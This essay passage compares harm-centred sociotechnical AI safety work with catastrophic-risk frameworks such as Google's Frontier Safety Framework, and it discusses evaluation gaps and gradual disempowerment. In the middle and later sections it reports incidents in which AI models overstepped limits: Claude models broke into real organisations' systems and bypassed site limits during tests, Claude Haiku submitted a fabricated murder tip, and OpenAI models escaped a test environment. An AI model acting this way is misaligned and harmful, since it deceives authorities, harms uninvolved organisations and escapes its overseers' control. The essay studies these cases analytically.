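In a later paper, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) do not take a side on whether the widening of "safety" is progress. They think it helps that developers have to state which harms they have considered, but they also see it leading to disputes and vagueness. They point out that the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and who is responsible for what. This matters for the proposal to leave discrimination to ethics, because practitioners in the 2022 interviews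 described companies where teams could opt into ethical review. If a harm moved from "safety" to "ethics", teams might no longer schedule time for it.

### Who decides, and whether inequality is a control problem

Safety engineers accept some risk. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and somebody has to decide what is unacceptable. Fearnley and Habli say this takes value judgements, which engineers base on existing good practice in their industry. A new kind of product has little good practice to draw on. Shelby and colleagues want affected communities to have a say, and the obvious place for this in STPA is the first step, where the analyst lists losses. But STPA does not require the analyst to invite them or to put their losses ahead of the company's. In the image-generator study, a single entry, "loss of reputation",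 covered both the artist's reputation and the company's.

The harder disagreement is over whether an analyst can treat social inequality as a control problem. Much of it involves decisions that an STPA diagram can represent. A vendor chooses whose voices to collect, an employer chooses whether to offer an alternative interview, and a regulator chooses whether to check. For each decision, the analyst can ask what feedback the decision-maker lacks and write a requirement to supply it.

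The control diagram for the car app doesn't show who should control the car. The former boyfriend appears in it as a controller with working commands and excellent feedback, and the car does exactly what he tells it to. An analyst can mark his commands as unsafe, but only after deciding that the woman should control the car and he should not, and STPA doesn't supply that decision. Nearly everyone would agree on it in this case, but people agree much less about how far an employer may go in screening applicants. An analyst who takes the employer's authority for granted when drawing the diagram has already decided part of that question. Inequality also has causes that no single controller directs, such as the long history that left some dialects out of recorded speech. STPA can help a company avoid adding to these causes, which is useful, but it cannot explain them.

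Safety engineering's history suggests a further limit. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that the hazards were well known, contrary to the common view that nobody could have foreseen these accidents, and that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them. Kroll and Smart also co-wrote the interview study, in which a research scientist described product teams setting aside work on social risks because it did not count towards how the company measured their performance.

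If they are right, engineers need to understand power even to prevent the physical accidents that their discipline first studied. Better hazard analysis would help when a company does not know what its product is doing to people, but much less when the company knows and keeps using the interview scores because they save its recruiters time.

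## How the account compares with catastrophic-risk approaches

Most of the accidents that safety engineers study are limited to one aircraft, one chemical plant, or the towns downwind of it. Another part of AI safety prioritizes harm that is very large or irreversible, such as an attack with an engineered virus or humans losing control of AI systems. Shelby does not appear to have published a view on this catastrophic-risk approach, so anyone comparing the two has to infer her position from her work on harm.

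More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley in Britain. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* lists its three categories of risk: malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including a possible loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, some of these risks already cause visible harm, while others are uncertain but potentially severe. People who take the catastrophic-risk approach prioritize the latter.

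Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns that priority into a procedure. It covers severe risks and, at a lower threshold, significant ones, and leaves the rest to the company's other policies. Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the smallest set of capabilities it would need, which they call a critical capability level. The framework has levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for large-scale manipulation, and for AI research. AI research is included because a model that speeds it up could leave society less able to manage the other risks.

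Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model is to each level. If the model reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable. If it reaches one, Google adds safeguards, protects the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| | Shelby and colleagues | Catastrophic-risk approach |
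|---|---|---|
| What is examined | A system in use, with the people and institutions around it | What a model can do, and what it tends to do |
| What counts as evidence | Accounts from people affected, and studies of use | Capability tests, threat scenarios and expert judgement |
| How severity is weighed | No threshold and no ranking | Very large or irreversible harm comes first |
| Who is harmed | Particular people, often those with less social power | Whole populations, including people who never use AI |
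| What the remedy is | Changes to technology, its use and society | Safeguards, secure weights, and delaying or withholding release |

When weighing severity, Google also counts it in favour of release if rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, because one more such model probably adds little risk. This makes sense for a capability that an attacker needs to find only once, but much less sense for the harms in Shelby's taxonomy. If an applicant loses a job because interview software misheard her, she is harmed even if a competitor's software would have misheard her too.

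### The case for context

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to give context a formal place in testing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, cite Shelby's taxonomy and draw on the same systems view of safety as STPA. They divide evaluation into three layers, and explain them using misinformation:

- *Capability.* Does the system produce false statements?
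- *Human interaction.* Do people believe them? This depends on who is using the system, for what, and whether the product labels its output clearly.
- *Systemic impact.* Do the falsehoods damage public knowledge or trust in the media? This depends partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people trust.

Evaluators do not have to assess the layers in order. They can study the labour market before a model exists, for example by looking at how a comparable technology affected it.

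The same layers can be used to evaluate a catastrophic risk. A capability test might measure whether a model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. An interaction study would compare novices who had the model with novices who had only a search engine. At the systemic layer, an evaluator would check whether companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. A government could reduce the risk at that layer without changing the model.

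Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations that existed by October 2023 and found that very few went beyond the first layer, capability. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) gives the shares as 85.6 per cent for capability, 9.1 per cent for human interaction and 5.3 per cent for systemic impact. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* reverses the last two figures, so it is uncertain which figure belongs to which layer.

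*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an expanded review of more than 200 evaluations up to December 2023, found the same gap. It suggests the gap exists because AI developers know and like automated benchmarks, and because outsiders can often test a company's model only by sending it prompts. Both reviews counted published evaluations, not how often anyone ran them.

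These counts are three years old, and later papers describe evaluation practice without repeating them. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, noted growing interest in interactive tests but said that developers still used fixed benchmarks to decide on releases and that few studies followed users over time. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, found conventional evaluation poorly suited to the human and social factors in schools, hospitals and workplaces. Google's 2026 framework provides for monitoring after release and learning from incidents, but it still centres on capability tests.

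Records of actual harm also support looking at context. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and recorded every failure that contributed to each. They counted 301 failures in how people used the system, 198 of which were malicious use, and 118 failures in development and evaluation. Most incidents harmed somebody who had not been using the system, such as a woman depicted in a fake pornographic video.

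Li and colleagues warn that the news probably over-reports sensational cases like deepfakes. When a report did not give the outcome, they assumed the worst, so some of the harms are hypothetical. Records of past incidents also provide little evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

### Capabilities that are dangerous almost anywhere

Context matters less when a very large number of people can use a dangerous capability. Suppose a model with 500 million users could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and one user in ten million wanted to make one. Most of those 50 people would probably fail for lack of skill, money or equipment, but the developer would be relying on all of them to fail. If somebody stole the weights, the developer would also lose control over who used the model and how.

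The other argument is that a society may not get the chance to apply what it learns from a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. Shelby and colleagues built their taxonomy from harms that people had experienced and described, and a company can use it to prevent similar harm to others. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the information scientist Chirag Shah partly agrees with critics who think AI companies use frightening scenarios to distract from present problems. But he also thinks that security failures could be more devastating than other harms, and that people may have no time to react to them or reverse them.

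Both arguments are good reasons to test for some capabilities before anybody is hurt. Context still matters for those capabilities, because each of the 50 people would also need a laboratory and materials. Google's staff have to make assumptions about such people when they work out how a model could lead to severe harm, and testing the model cannot show that those assumptions are wrong. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

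Noah Smith, a computer scientist interviewed in the same article, makes a similar point about recent cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. "We don't know enough about the cage the beast was in," he says. The risk depended on each agent's tools, permissions and safeguards.

Capability tests deserve priority when many people could misuse a model, a single successful misuse would be disastrous, and nobody could repair the damage. Interview software meets none of these conditions, so an employer would learn more from finding out what happened to its deaf applicants than from capability tests.

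### Extinction and harm without a released product

The 2023 definition treats harm as an adverse lived experience, which fits human extinction poorly. It covers the fear and pain of people who die, but not the loss of everyone who would have lived later, because nobody experiences that loss. Taken literally, it implies that a sudden, painless extinction would not be a harm. Yet the lost future is central to the definition of existential risk that Li and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

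As with private fake nudes, calling this outcome harmful requires a second definition of harm, such as damage to people's interests whether or not they experience it. Li and colleagues use a definition of this kind, and Shelby and her co-authors could adopt it without giving up their account of how harm arises.

The definition also refers to a system's "deployment and operation in the world", which leaves open whether it covers models that only their developer uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. A later search covered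 about 481 million.

Nobody had deployed these models to customers in that setting, but they were operating in the world, and any employee who had to deal with a break-in had an adverse experience. The harm therefore fits the definition on a modest reading of "operation". The practical advice that goes with the definition is harder to adapt, because a product team that pictures its future users and asks what could go wrong for them would not think of a company with no connection to the product.

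Google's framework only partly covers internal use. For dangerous capabilities that outsiders might misuse, it requires safeguards on use only when Google releases the model externally. For models that reach its capability levels for AI research, it also requires these safeguards for high-risk internal use.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

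Someone concerned with catastrophic risk would probably look first at the model's conduct. It sent the authorities a tip containing false information in a murder case, and the headline of Sinkewicz (2026), *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*, goes further. On this view, the act mattered little in itself, but a model that does not distinguish an exercise from a real police form could do much more damage with access to a bank or a power grid. The remedy is better training, and Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

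Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, all with "minimal real-world impact". Every web agent has to be able to fill in forms, so a test for dangerous capabilities would not have identified the problem.

Shelby's account directs attention to the arrangements around the model. Anthropic let the model act on randomly chosen live websites, and random selection will eventually include a page where a false entry matters. Nobody stopped the submission, and the police did not know about it for almost twelve weeks. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That change would have prevented the false tip even if the model had behaved the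 same way.

The tip never reached a detective, partly because of how the police website handled tips. Under the 2023 definition, the submission itself therefore harmed almost nobody, although the news may have distressed the victim's family. A safety engineer would still call the test a hazard, because thousands of such tips could bury the real ones. Li and colleagues call this harm overburdening ecosystems, and machine-written stories have similarly led some magazines to close their submission pages. The police could demand proof of identity from everyone who sends a tip, but that might frighten off real witnesses.

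Anthropic needed both remedies. Cutting off web access during tests protects the public from those tests, but it doesn't help a customer who sends a released model to a live website. Better training makes a false entry less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The two approaches come closest in work on catastrophes that build up slowly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust reinforce one another and weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

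Most of these smaller harms already appear in Shelby's taxonomy, many of them as social-system harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, the taxonomy's lack of a severity threshold has an advantage, because a team that screened out everything below catastrophe would miss the smaller harms that build up to this kind of catastrophe. Her scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is.

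*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, gives a more detailed argument that humans could permanently lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions depend less on people, and strikes or protests become less effective. These changes also reinforce one another. For instance, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits lobbying for weaker labour laws, which then make it easier to replace the rest.

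Every model in that story could pass its safety tests, since the danger comes from what institutions do with the models. This is close to Shelby's view of harm, but Shelby and colleagues study inequalities of power among people, while Kulveit and his co-authors mostly consider humanity's power as a whole. Attention to inequality improves Kulveit's account, because the loss of influence would almost certainly be uneven. People whose employers and governments already find them easy to ignore would probably lose influence first, and their experience could serve as an early warning.

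That warning might be hard to detect because, as Li and colleagues point out, incident databases record single events, so harm that builds up over years rarely appears in them. The loss also might not be permanent, since people might use their votes and property rights to stop the process while they still had both.

### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

Jenny Domino, a legal scholar, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, think the catastrophic-risk approach already gets too much attention. In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), they write that warnings from the heads of AI companies have dominated public discussion, and ask what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They also object to treating risk as an objective property of models, because people choose which risks to name and measure. Treating it that way, they argue, leaves responsibility to AI companies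 and their technical experts and draws attention away from accountability and redress.

One of their examples is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation did not cover governance but still described several human design decisions that contributed to the break-in.

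*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested one version of the complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

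This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that one fear pushes out another. The evidence is weaker for months of news coverage than for a few headlines. It also doesn't answer most of Domino and Weedon's complaint, which is mainly about what companies and governments measure and whom they hold responsible. Although voters can worry about two things at once, a company that assigns an engineer to test for biological weapons cannot have that engineer test speech recognition the same week.

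Rauh and colleagues found that tests concentrated on models rather than context, but 95 of the evaluations they reviewed concerned representation and toxicity, which are present harms. At least in 2023, then, researchers could neglect context while still studying present harms. These counts also do not show whether catastrophic risk has since drawn resources away from that work. Answering that would require comparing budgets, staff numbers and companies' reasons for delaying releases.
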